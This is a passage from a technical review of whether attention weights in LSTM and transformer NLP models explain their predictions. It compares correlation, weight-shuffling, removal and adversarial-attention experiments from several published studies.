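|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.59, 0.58 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.31, 0.48 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
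| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |

The fourth column refers to the correlation between BiLSTM attention and gradients. It is close to 1 for CNN, where tau is only 0.20, but below 0.6 for SST, where tau is about twice as high. The reason is text length. If two rankings of $n$ tokens are unrelated, tau varies around 0 with a standard deviation of

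$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

At the 5 per cent level, tau has to exceed about 0.33 to be significant in a text of 19 tokens, but only about 0.05 in a text of 761 tokens. A significant result on a CNN article therefore means that the two rankings are probably related, but they may not be similar. With a tau of 0.20, for example, they disagree on the order of 40 per cent of token pairs.

These figures come from the version of the paper that Jain and Wallace revised after the conference. For the two-fact bAbI task, tau with gradients was −0.02 in the conference version and is 0.17 in the revision. The model's accuracy on that task also fell from 0.65 to 0.48, so Jain and Wallace had evidently retrained it. For one class of SNLI, tau with leave-one-out scores rose from 0.16 to 0.44. The gap between the two encoders appears in both versions, but small differences between datasets probably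 mean little.

Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, repeated the BiLSTM experiment on SST and IMDB with new code. Their correlations were somewhat lower, at 0.19 to 0.32 with gradients and 0.17 to 0.25 with leave-one-out scores.

### Models that hardly need attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute much of Jain and Wallace's case but call the correlation experiments "convincing". Their doubts about the datasets still bear on those experiments. When they retrained the BiLSTM classifiers with equal attention on every token, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, barely fell on two of the tasks, from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. If a model performs just as well without learned attention, its attention weights may have no clear meaning, and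 a low correlation with other scores isn't surprising.

The lowest correlations in the table are for 20 Newsgroups. Excluding the two news datasets, the correlations between BiLSTM attention and gradients on classification tasks range from 0.37 to 0.47, still well below those for the averaging encoders.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, found the same gap between LSTMs and averaging encoders on much longer texts, with average lengths of about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. Their models used intensive-care patients' notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year and which of 25 conditions the patient had, and used hip or knee surgery patients' notes to predict complications. Mean tau between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 for LSTMs and 0.55 to 0.89 for averaging encoders, and the correlation was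 significant for every text. The difference was largest for the 25 conditions, where mean tau was 0.24 for LSTMs and 0.89 for averaging encoders.

Adding attention to the LSTMs raised the area under the ROC curve (the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year. Weak correlations therefore also occur on tasks where attention helps. The comparison is less strict than Wiegreffe and Pinter's, though, because an LSTM without an attention layer may do worse on long notes than one that averages its hidden states.

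### Why averaging encoders agree with gradients

The high correlations for averaging encoders follow largely from how the models work. As in Lopardo and colleagues' one-layer classifier, each word's gradient is its attention weight $\alpha_t$ times a factor that depends on the word, so the comparison is between the attention weight and a multiple of itself. In a BiLSTM, word $t$ affects every hidden state. With fixed attention weights and a linear readout $w$, the derivative of the output $z$ (before the final squashing function) is

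$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\, w^\top \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

This sum includes the attention weights of all the positions, and $\alpha_t$ may play only a small part.

For averaging encoders, an idealised calculation roughly estimates how much agreement the shared attention weight produces on its own. If the attention weight and the word-dependent factor are unrelated, and their logarithms are normally distributed with the same spread, tau between the attention weight and the product is 0.5. If the logarithm of the attention weight has twice the spread of the other factor's, tau is about 0.70. The observed values of 0.48 to 0.84 are in much the same range, so they don't show that averaging encoders learn to attend to the words with the most influential content.

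More accurate models need not have higher correlations between attention and importance scores. Jain and Wallace note that their averaging encoders did about as well as BiLSTMs on classification but much worse on question answering, where the highest tau occurs.

### Gradients and leave-one-out scores as yardsticks

A low tau between two scores doesn't show which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace say they don't regard gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective. They argue that attention agrees poorly with both gradients and leave-one-out scores, which agree better with each other. On average, tau between gradients and leave-one-out scores was more than 0.2 higher than tau between BiLSTM attention and leave-one-out scores, and about 0.25 higher than tau between attention and gradients. SNLI was an exception in the comparison with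 leave-one-out scores.

This agreement between the gradient and word-removal scores is weaker support than it may seem, because the two are related. The gradient score in these experiments is close to input-times-gradient, which can serve as a first-order estimate of the effect of removing a word. The two scores can therefore agree and share the same errors. For instance, both can give a low score to a word whose contribution another word duplicates. Still, a heatmap that disagrees with both scores is a poor guide to the effect of changing or removing a word.

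### Noise from unimportant words

Tau gives the same weight to every pair of tokens, including pairs of words that hardly matter. It can therefore be low even when attention and gradients agree on the top five tokens, which may be all that a person notices in a heatmap. If both put the same five tokens first in the same order, and ordered everything else at random, the expected tau would be about 0.005 for a diabetes summary of average length, which has about 1.7 million pairs, and about 0.06 for an average IMDB review.

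Jain and Wallace report better agreement between attention and the other scores where a few words reliably indicate the positive class, as in the diabetes summaries. But the average tau between attention and gradients is lower for summaries that the model classified as positive (0.38) than for the others (0.47).

They accept that noise from irrelevant words may lower tau, but they argue that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was considerably higher. They add that it should also affect averaging encoders, whose attention agreed with leave-one-out scores better than BiLSTM attention did, by about 0.375 on average.

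Neither reply rules out noise that affects only the BiLSTM's attention weights. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may agree on the order of minor words as well as major ones. In an averaging encoder, attention multiplies the gradient of every word, including minor ones. A BiLSTM's attention could match the other scores on the important words but still produce a low tau because it differs on the rest.

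Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, objected to tau for this reason and used Pearson's correlation instead, which depends on the sizes of the scores. For example, a five-token text might have attention weights of 0.80, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, and importance scores of 0.80, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Both lists put the first token far ahead but rank the other four in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation is 0.99, and tau is −0.2.

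Results for trained models show a similar gap between Pearson's correlation and Kendall's tau. For an ordinary LSTM on 20 Newsgroups, Mohankumar and colleagues report a mean Pearson correlation of 0.72 between attention and gradients, while Jain and Wallace found a mean tau of about 0.1. On IMDB the figures are 0.80 and 0.37. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two groups trained different models and Pearson's correlation is usually higher than tau even when there are no dominant tokens. But the large gap on 20 Newsgroups suggests that attention and gradients often gave high scores to the same few words and ranked the rest differently.

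### Comparing only the top words

Jain and Wallace also concede that agreement may be strong for the top $k$ words. They saw two difficulties in testing this, because someone has to choose $k$ and the two scores may have different top words. Neely and Schouten addressed both. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero, and set $k$ to the number of non-zero weights. To compare lists with different members, they used an existing generalisation of tau that was already implemented in Jain and Wallace's code.

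The results depended on the similarity function that produces the raw attention scores. The table gives the mean tau between attention and gradients for each class.

| Dataset and similarity function | Sparsemax, all tokens | Sparsemax, tokens with non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| SST, additive | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.82, 0.78 |
| IMDB, additive | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.72, 0.83 |
| SST, dot product | 0.26, 0.02 | 0.26, 0.03 |
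| IMDB, dot product | 0.44, 0.35 | 0.65, 0.48 |

With additive attention, which Jain and Wallace also used for their main results, the correlation for the top words was high. Correlations with leave-one-out scores were similar or higher, between 0.82 and 0.91. With dot-product attention, the improvement was smaller on IMDB and absent on SST.

The correlations vary a lot between texts, despite the high averages. For additive attention, the correlations with gradients have standard deviations between 0.40 and 0.53, so some texts must have had low or negative correlations. When only a few tokens have non-zero weights, a single disagreement in ranking can change tau considerably.

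Sparsemax also changes the model. Neely and Schouten included a comparison using ordinary softmax weights and a fixed $k$, apparently the average number of non-zero weights. In that comparison, tau between additive attention and gradients was 0.31 to 0.42, not much above the 0.19 to 0.32 they found when they repeated Jain and Wallace's experiment. Their experiments therefore provide evidence of close agreement on the top words for one kind of sparse attention, but little for softmax attention, which the dispute was originally about.

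### Hidden states that point the same way

Jain and Wallace suspected that attention agreed poorly with importance scores because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words before attention is applied. If so, changing the encoder should improve the agreement.

Mohankumar and colleagues tested a related idea, that attention weights mean little when the hidden states are nearly alike. They measured the likeness by conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean $\bar h$ of all $T$ hidden states:

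$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar h)$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. If the vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, conicity is $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, or about 0.23 for 19 tokens and 0.07 for 179. Mohankumar and colleagues got similar values for random directions, 0.25 for SST and 0.08 for IMDB. The hidden states of ordinary LSTMs had a conicity of 0.68 and 0.69 on these two datasets, and between 0.43 and 0.77 across all the datasets. Any weighted average of vectors in such a narrow cone also lies in the cone.

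They built two modified models. The Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden state $\hat h_t$ its component along the sum $\bar h_t$ of the earlier ones:

$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top \bar h_t}{\bar h_t^\top \bar h_t}\,\bar h_t$$

The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary architecture but adds a penalty proportional to conicity during training, so the model can keep some similarity between hidden states where it helps. The Diversity and Orthogonal LSTMs both greatly reduced conicity, though accuracy usually fell slightly. The largest drops were on the CNN dataset, where accuracy fell from 63.1 per cent to 58.2 for the Diversity LSTM and 54.3 for the Orthogonal LSTM. On the two-fact bAbI task, the Orthogonal LSTM raised accuracy from 40.1 to 56.1 per cent.

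Mohankumar and colleagues report correlations with gradients and integrated gradients for the Diversity LSTM only. Each table cell gives the value for the ordinary LSTM, then the value for the Diversity LSTM. The Quora task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy (%) | Pearson correlation with gradients | Pearson correlation with integrated gradients |
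|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68, 0.20 | 81.8, 80.0 | 0.71, 0.83 | 0.62, 0.79 |
| IMDB | 0.69, 0.08 | 89.5, 88.5 | 0.80, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.78 |
| SNLI | 0.56, 0.12 | 78.2, 77.0 | 0.58, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.26 |
| Quora | 0.59, 0.04 | 78.7, 78.4 | 0.19, 0.58 | −0.06, 0.21 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.56, 0.07 | 99.1, 100.0 | 0.56, 0.91 | 0.33, 0.91 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.48, 0.05 | 40.1, 40.2 | 0.16, 0.70 | 0.05, 0.75 |
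| CNN | 0.45, 0.06 | 63.1, 58.2 | 0.58, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.66 |

Across all 14 datasets, attention's average correlation with gradients rose from 0.54 to 0.76, and with integrated gradients from 0.39 to 0.65. Mohankumar and colleagues report the first change as an average increase of 65 per cent, but a few very low starting values inflate that figure. The median increase is about 31 per cent. On SNLI, both correlations fell, even though conicity fell there as well.

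Mohankumar and colleagues also report two results that don't depend on gradients. On Yelp restaurant reviews, punctuation made up 11.0 per cent of the tokens and received 28.6 per cent of the ordinary LSTM's attention, compared with 3.1 per cent of the Diversity LSTM's. They also trained a separate model to extract a short set of words from which each classifier could still make accurate predictions. On SST, the ordinary LSTM's extracts contained 24 per cent of the words and received 35 per cent of its attention, while the Diversity LSTM's contained 17.5 per cent of the words and received 62 per cent. In their survey, 15 annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps for 62 to 99 per cent of examples, depending on the dataset, but this is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the extracts because the annotators could judge only whether the heatmaps looked sensible.

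### Similar hidden states and mixed words

Hidden states can be similar without containing much information about each other's words, and the Diversity LSTM's results don't fully separate the two explanations. On SST, its accuracy was 80.0 per cent, no better than the 80.1 per cent achieved by a model that processed each word separately before attention. The penalty may have raised the correlation on SST by making the LSTM behave more like an averaging encoder. That can't be the whole explanation on the one-fact bAbI task, where the word-by-word model was right only 42 per cent of the time. The Diversity LSTM must have combined information from several words to answer every question correctly, yet its attention had a correlation of 0.91 with gradients.

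Conicity is also an unreliable measure of whether attention matters. Suppose we add the same vector $c$ to every hidden state. The attention weights sum to 1, so the weighted average shifts by exactly $c$, whatever the weights are. We can cancel this shift by changing the final layer's bias, and adjust the attention layer similarly so that its weights stay the same. The predictions and their dependence on attention don't change, but a long enough $c$ brings conicity close to 1. Whether attention matters depends on whether the hidden states differ in ways that the final layer uses.

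*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) measured this more directly. For each hidden state in a BiLSTM, it computed the probability the model would predict if that position received all the attention. In an ordinary AG News model with additive attention, the average probability from a single position was 0.887. Most positions evidently already encoded the answer, including those of words unrelated to the topic, so it made little difference which ones received attention. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that equal weights work about as well as learned ones on that dataset.

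They then trained models to keep each hidden state close to its own word. One method, which they call tying, adds a penalty for the squared distance between a word's hidden state and its embedding:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another trains the encoder to predict masked words alongside the main task. With tying, the average single-position probability fell from 0.887 to 0.615 on AG News and from 0.712 to 0.586 on SST, while the F1 score fell by about one point or less. Single words thus became less able to determine the prediction alone, as one would expect if neutral words stopped carrying the sentiment or topic of their neighbours.

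Tutek and Šnajder also estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which is higher when a hidden state contains more information about its own word. For frequent words in SST, it was 2.32 in the ordinary model and 4.87 with tying. For IMDB, the values were 2.46 and 5.19. Ordinary BiLSTMs had therefore lost much of the information about the word at each position, as Jain and Wallace's explanation requires.

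Tutek and Šnajder did not test whether tying improves the correlation with gradients or leave-one-out scores, but their mutual information estimates for the ordinary models are somewhat related to Jain and Wallace's correlations. Of the five datasets with both figures, 20 Newsgroups has the lowest mutual information (1.57) and the lowest tau with gradients (about 0.1), and the anaemia summaries have the highest of both (3.71 and about 0.43). The other three have nearly equal tau values, so the pattern depends mainly on the highest and lowest datasets.

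## Experiments that change the attention weights

A low rank correlation leaves open which of the two scores is at fault. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by changing a trained model's attention weights and watching its output, which requires no second score. They run the encoder once, keep its hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ as they are, and recompute only the last steps with different weights $\alpha$:

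$$\hat y(\alpha) = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the final layer, and $\sigma$ turns its raw output into probabilities. If a heatmap explains a prediction, weights that highlight other words should lead to a different prediction. The experiment differs from deleting a word, because deletion changes the neighbouring hidden states in a recurrent encoder.

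### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights among the word positions in each test text 100 times. They measured the total variation distance between the new and original predictions and took the median over the shuffles. For the film review with the phrase "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006. In every dataset, they found texts where one word had a large share of the attention and shuffling still made almost no difference to the prediction.

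The model with a single attention layer and a linear readout helps to explain this. In the earlier three-token example, "film", "superb" and "awful" have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, readouts of 0.1, 2.0 and −3.0, and an output of 0.36. The other five ways of assigning the weights give outputs of 0.93, 0.31, −0.64, −1.19 and −1.57. In general, the outputs over all shuffles have a standard deviation of

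$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i \Big(a_i - \frac1n\Big)^2 \sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2}$$

where $\bar u$ is the mean readout. For this example it is about 0.90. Shuffling therefore has a large effect only if the weights are uneven and the readouts differ. If a BiLSTM has spread the sentiment of the review over all its positions, the readouts are nearly equal and no shuffle can change much, however uneven the weights are.

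The diabetes task was an exception, because shuffling changed the prediction a lot when the model had classified a patient as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that the prediction drops when the few words that reliably indicate diabetes lose their attention weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling also had a considerable effect on the CNN question-answering task, where the model must choose among many names.

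### Searching for different weights with the same output

A shuffle tries alternatives at random. Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that leave the prediction almost unchanged, which they call adversarial attention. For each text they looked for $k$ new lists of weights, $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$, that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha\big] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}\big]$$

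where $\hat\alpha$ is the original list. The first sum moves the new lists away from the original, and the second moves them away from each other. The total variation distance between the new and original predictions could be at most 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. They allowed more for question answering because small differences across many possible answers can add up.

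The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two lists of weights through their average $m$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac12\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac12\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical lists and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when no token has weight in both lists. In the three-token example, the most different list that still gives exactly 0.36 puts no attention on "film", 0.672 on "superb" and 0.328 on "awful". Its divergence from the original is about 0.28, well below the maximum. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, and the search has to preserve only one number, so it has far more lists to choose from.

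For many texts, the search found attention weights that diverged from the originals by almost the maximum possible amount. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the original attention gave one word a large weight. The Diabetes dataset was again the exception, because divergence was low for summaries that the model classified as positive. It was high for the other summaries, which contain no particular word that the model needs to attend to.

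Some of these alternative weights are less strange than their divergence from the original weights suggests. One bAbI story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The adversarial weights move from one "garden" to the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that the adversarial weights in the question-answering examples generally move to another copy of the right word, so it's no surprise that the answer stays the same.

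The tolerance also allows large changes in the raw output when a prediction is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a raw output of −4.6, and any raw output below about −3.9 gives a probability under 0.02. The search can therefore accept weights that make the raw output much more negative, so the calculations behind two nearly identical predictions may differ.

### Removing the items with the most attention

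Serrano and Smith tested whether the items with the most attention matter most to the decision, which is closer to what people use a heatmap to find out. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the average vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened during training.

They used four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions with ten topics, IMDB reviews with ten rating levels, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five rating levels each. Half of their models were hierarchical attention networks, which first combine the words of each sentence and then combine the sentences with a second attention layer. The other half had one attention layer over all the words. Each design had three versions for each dataset, making 24 models in total. One version had a recurrent encoder, one had a convolutional encoder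 that mixes a word only with its two neighbours on either side, and one had no encoder. The tests always changed the last attention layer, so the tests on hierarchical networks removed whole sentences.

The first test compared the effect of removing the item with the highest weight to that of removing another item chosen at random. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output distribution more. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar weights. But many of the differences in effect were close to zero, even when the weights differed by 0.4. The table gives results for the hierarchical network with a recurrent encoder.

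| Dataset | Only removing the top item changes the decision (%) | Neither removal changes it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 87.7 |

Serrano and Smith found it surprising that one removal so rarely changed the decision, because most of these texts have fewer than ten sentences. They suggest that redundancy is part of the reason, since any of several sentences may be enough to identify a question about sport. The leave-one-out formula for a single attention layer gives another reason. It applies exactly to each class score here, because the final layer is linear and the remaining vectors do not change. By that formula, removing even a sentence with half of the attention does not change the score if the sentence's readout equals the current average.

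### Removing items until the decision flips

In the second test, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals because it puts the decisive items first. They compared four rankings: random order, attention, the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight. They left out texts for which the decision did not change even when they replaced the whole attention output with a zero vector.

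With a linear final layer, the gradient has a simple form. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, $c$ is the predicted class, and $u_{k,i}$ is item $i$'s readout for class $k$, then

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_i} = p_c\Big(u_{c,i} - \sum_k p_k\, u_{k,i}\Big)$$

The gradient ranking therefore orders the items by how strongly their content favours the predicted class over the others, without considering their attention weights. The product ranking multiplies this measure by the attention weight.

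In the three-token example, the attention ranking puts "film" first. Removing it raises the output from 0.36 to 0.75, and the output stays positive until "superb" is also removed. The other two rankings put "superb" first, and removing it alone lowers the output to −0.34.

Removing attention weights from largest to smallest usually flipped the model's decision after fewer removals than removing them in random order, but it often took many more removals than ranking them by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of attention weight and gradient often did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

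Attention is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its weights have no sign. An item may have a large weight because it is strong evidence against the predicted class, in which case removing it makes the decision firmer. Serrano and Smith concede that a looser definition of importance would count influence on any class. Their results are therefore evidence against treating attention weights as a list of reasons for the decision, but weaker evidence on whether attention finds influential items, whether they favor the predicted class or not.

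When only one item was removed, removing the one with the highest attention weight flipped more decisions than removing the one with the highest gradient in 14 of the 24 models. Removing the item with the highest product of weight and gradient flipped more decisions than using attention alone in every case, and more than using the gradient alone in all but possibly a few. This fits the formula for the effect of a removal, which depends on both the weight and the readout.

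The number of words that had to be removed to change a decision depended heavily on the encoder. With a recurrent encoder and attention over words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the words were removed, even though these texts can have hundreds of words and the classifiers have at least five classes. Decisions changed much sooner with the convolutional encoder, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few words over many positions, which agrees with the correlation results for averaging encoders.

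### Weights as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the model computes attention weights with a component trained together with the encoder and the final layer, so the weights aren't free parameters. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that component and chose new ones separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained model would produce them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model's attention component.

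The second objection, from Wiegreffe and Pinter, is that attention may provide an explanation without providing the only one. When a final layer reduces 179 weighted positions to one number, several sets of weights could nearly always produce that number, but the model still used one of them.

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposes four tests. The first retrains the model with equal attention weights on every token. Based on the results, Wiegreffe and Pinter set aside the two news datasets. The first two rows of the table give the F1 scores for the datasets they kept.

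| Model and source of its attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

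The second test measures how much attention varies by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The models' attention weights were similar on SST but varied widely on diabetes summaries without the diagnosis. This makes it less surprising that the adversarial search found very different weights for those summaries.

The remaining rows of the table come from the third test, which uses a simple model that processes each word separately and then averages the results with attention weights fixed in advance. The model did better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself, and on IMDB it matched the full LSTM. This suggests that the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary, since arbitrary weights shouldn't help such a model.

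The LSTM's weights carry useful information, but the test doesn't establish that the LSTM itself relied on the highlighted words. An LSTM processes the whole text before it assigns its weights. If it has already identified a review as positive, it can put high weights on the positive words, and the word-by-word model can then recover the LSTM's prediction from those weights. Such weights would score well on the test even if the LSTM's own prediction depended very little on them.

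### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

The fourth test answers the objection about detached weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the predictions $\hat y_b$ of the original model while keeping its attention weights $\alpha_a$ far from the original $\alpha_b$. For each text the training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

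where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of $\alpha_a \ln(\alpha_a/\alpha_b)$ over the tokens. A larger $\lambda$ gives more reward for different attention. One set of parameters has to work for every text, which leaves much less freedom than a separate search for each.

The adversary still succeeded in most cases. The first value in each table cell is for a model that only imitates the predictions ($\lambda = 0$), and the second is for one with $\lambda = 0.001$.

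| Dataset | F1 | Mean distance between predictions | Mean divergence between attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.779, 0.690 | 0.012, 0.051 | 0.098, 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 0.936, 0.938 | 0.008, 0.030 | 0.056, 0.576 |
| SST | 0.816, 0.815 | 0.032, 0.038 | 0.075, 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0.906, 0.905 | 0.011, 0.022 | 0.043, 0.615 |

On three of the four datasets, the attention weights' divergence from the original weights came most of the way to its maximum of 0.69 without a meaningful loss in F1. On the diabetes dataset, F1 fell by 0.09, and the original predictions were hardest to reproduce with different attention weights for summaries with the diagnosis. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of these results support the view that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think Jain and Wallace's separate searches considerably exaggerate how easy it is.

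They put more emphasis on the last row of the earlier table, which uses weights from adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$. On SST and IMDB, the word-by-word model performed worse with these weights than with equal weights. The anaemia adversary was an exception, and they suggest this is partly because its weights stayed closer to the original. They conclude that the original attention captures something about the words that an adversary can't easily replace.

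On IMDB, however, the adversary itself classified reviews as well as the original LSTM, with an F1 of 0.905. It presumably moved information about the review's sentiment into hidden states at uninformative words and read it from there. If so, its weights would correctly show which positions it used, but a heatmap over the words would be badly misleading, which is close to the danger Jain and Wallace warned about. Because the original LSTM is a different network, the adversary's behaviour doesn't show whether the original heatmap is also misleading.

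### The reply and a partial agreement

Pinter first made these objections in a blog post. Jain and Wallace then revised their paper, and Jain published a reply, which he and Wiegreffe summarise in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain agrees that one should judge the attention component and not an isolated list of weights, but asks why researchers then display heatmaps for a handful of examples. He also agrees that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asks whether attention reveals which of them the model used. The word-by-word test doesn't answer that question, since it measures how useful the weights are to another model.

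By the time of the talk, the two sides had moved closer. Jain and Wiegreffe agree that both searches found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under conditions that depend on the dataset and model. They also offer a less favourable reading of the trained adversaries, in which neither the consistently small differences in predictions nor the large variation in attention between random starts supports a claim of faithfulness. In a joint 2020 paper, they had already taken a different approach, with a system that first selects words by their attention and then classifies the text from those words alone, so the other words can't influence the classifier directly.

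### Why sentence pairs and translation differ

Almost all of these experiments used classifiers that read a single text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) repeated the changes on translation and on tasks with two input texts. They gave every token equal attention, either throughout training or only when testing a trained model, and also shuffled the learned weights. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. For Multi30k, an English-German translation dataset, the measure is BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100.

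| Task | Learned weights | Equal, retrained | Equal, at test time only | Shuffled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

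The two columns for equal weights measure different things. Retraining shows whether the task needs attention, whereas changing the weights at test time shows whether a particular trained model uses it. On IMDB, the retrained model lost only 0.8 points, but the model changed at test time lost 6.3. A model may therefore rely on its attention even when another model could do without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's remark that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" does not account for this, but it seems right for AG News, where both losses were tiny.

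Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast between tasks to what the weights depend on. In a single-text classifier, the query is a fixed vector learned in training, so the weights depend only on the text. They argue that attention then works as a gate, which controls how much of each vector passes through, and that its weights don't reflect the model's reasoning. This argument doesn't apply to tasks with two texts, where the weights on one text depend on the other.

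The architecture may explain the large losses more simply. In these sentence-pair models, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first text, so the second text can affect the prediction only by changing the weights. Making the weights equal removes that influence, and accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9 per cent, about what guessing among three answers would achieve. The drop shows that the model needs attention, but any weights that carried the second text's information would prevent it, whether or not they ranked the words sensibly. Nor does calling single-text attention a gate settle whether its weights indicate importance, because a gate that shuts out unimportant words would be a reasonable guide to which words matter.

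Vashishth and colleagues' results for transformers fit this simpler account. Shuffling BERT's attention weights substantially reduced its performance, even on tasks with a single text. They say that the gate argument fails there because each token has its own weights over the others. But attention is also the only way information can pass from one token to another in a transformer. In the translation transformer, shuffling the weights in the first decoder layer or between the encoder and decoder did the most damage, and they themselves attribute this to blocking the flow of information.

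They also asked annotators whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction, for 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. With the original weights, annotators judged the words relevant in 84 per cent of IMDB reviews and 98.5 per cent of bAbI stories. Shuffling reduced the share of correct predictions from 91 to 84 per cent on IMDB, but from 98 to 24 per cent on bAbI. The IMDB heatmaps thus looked convincing even though the predictions barely depended on the attention weights.

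### Uniqueness and correct ranking

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same negative prediction. But the two heatmaps come from different calculations, and each could correctly describe its own. Suppose "superb", "great" and "film" have readouts of 2, 2 and 0 and attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The output is 1.8. With attention held fixed, the words contribute 1.2, 0.6 and 0. Their leave-one-out scores, with the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.30, 0.09 and −0.20. Attention ranks the words correctly by both measures. Swapping the weights of "superb" and "great" leaves the output at 1.8, and the swapped weights rank the words correctly for the new calculation.

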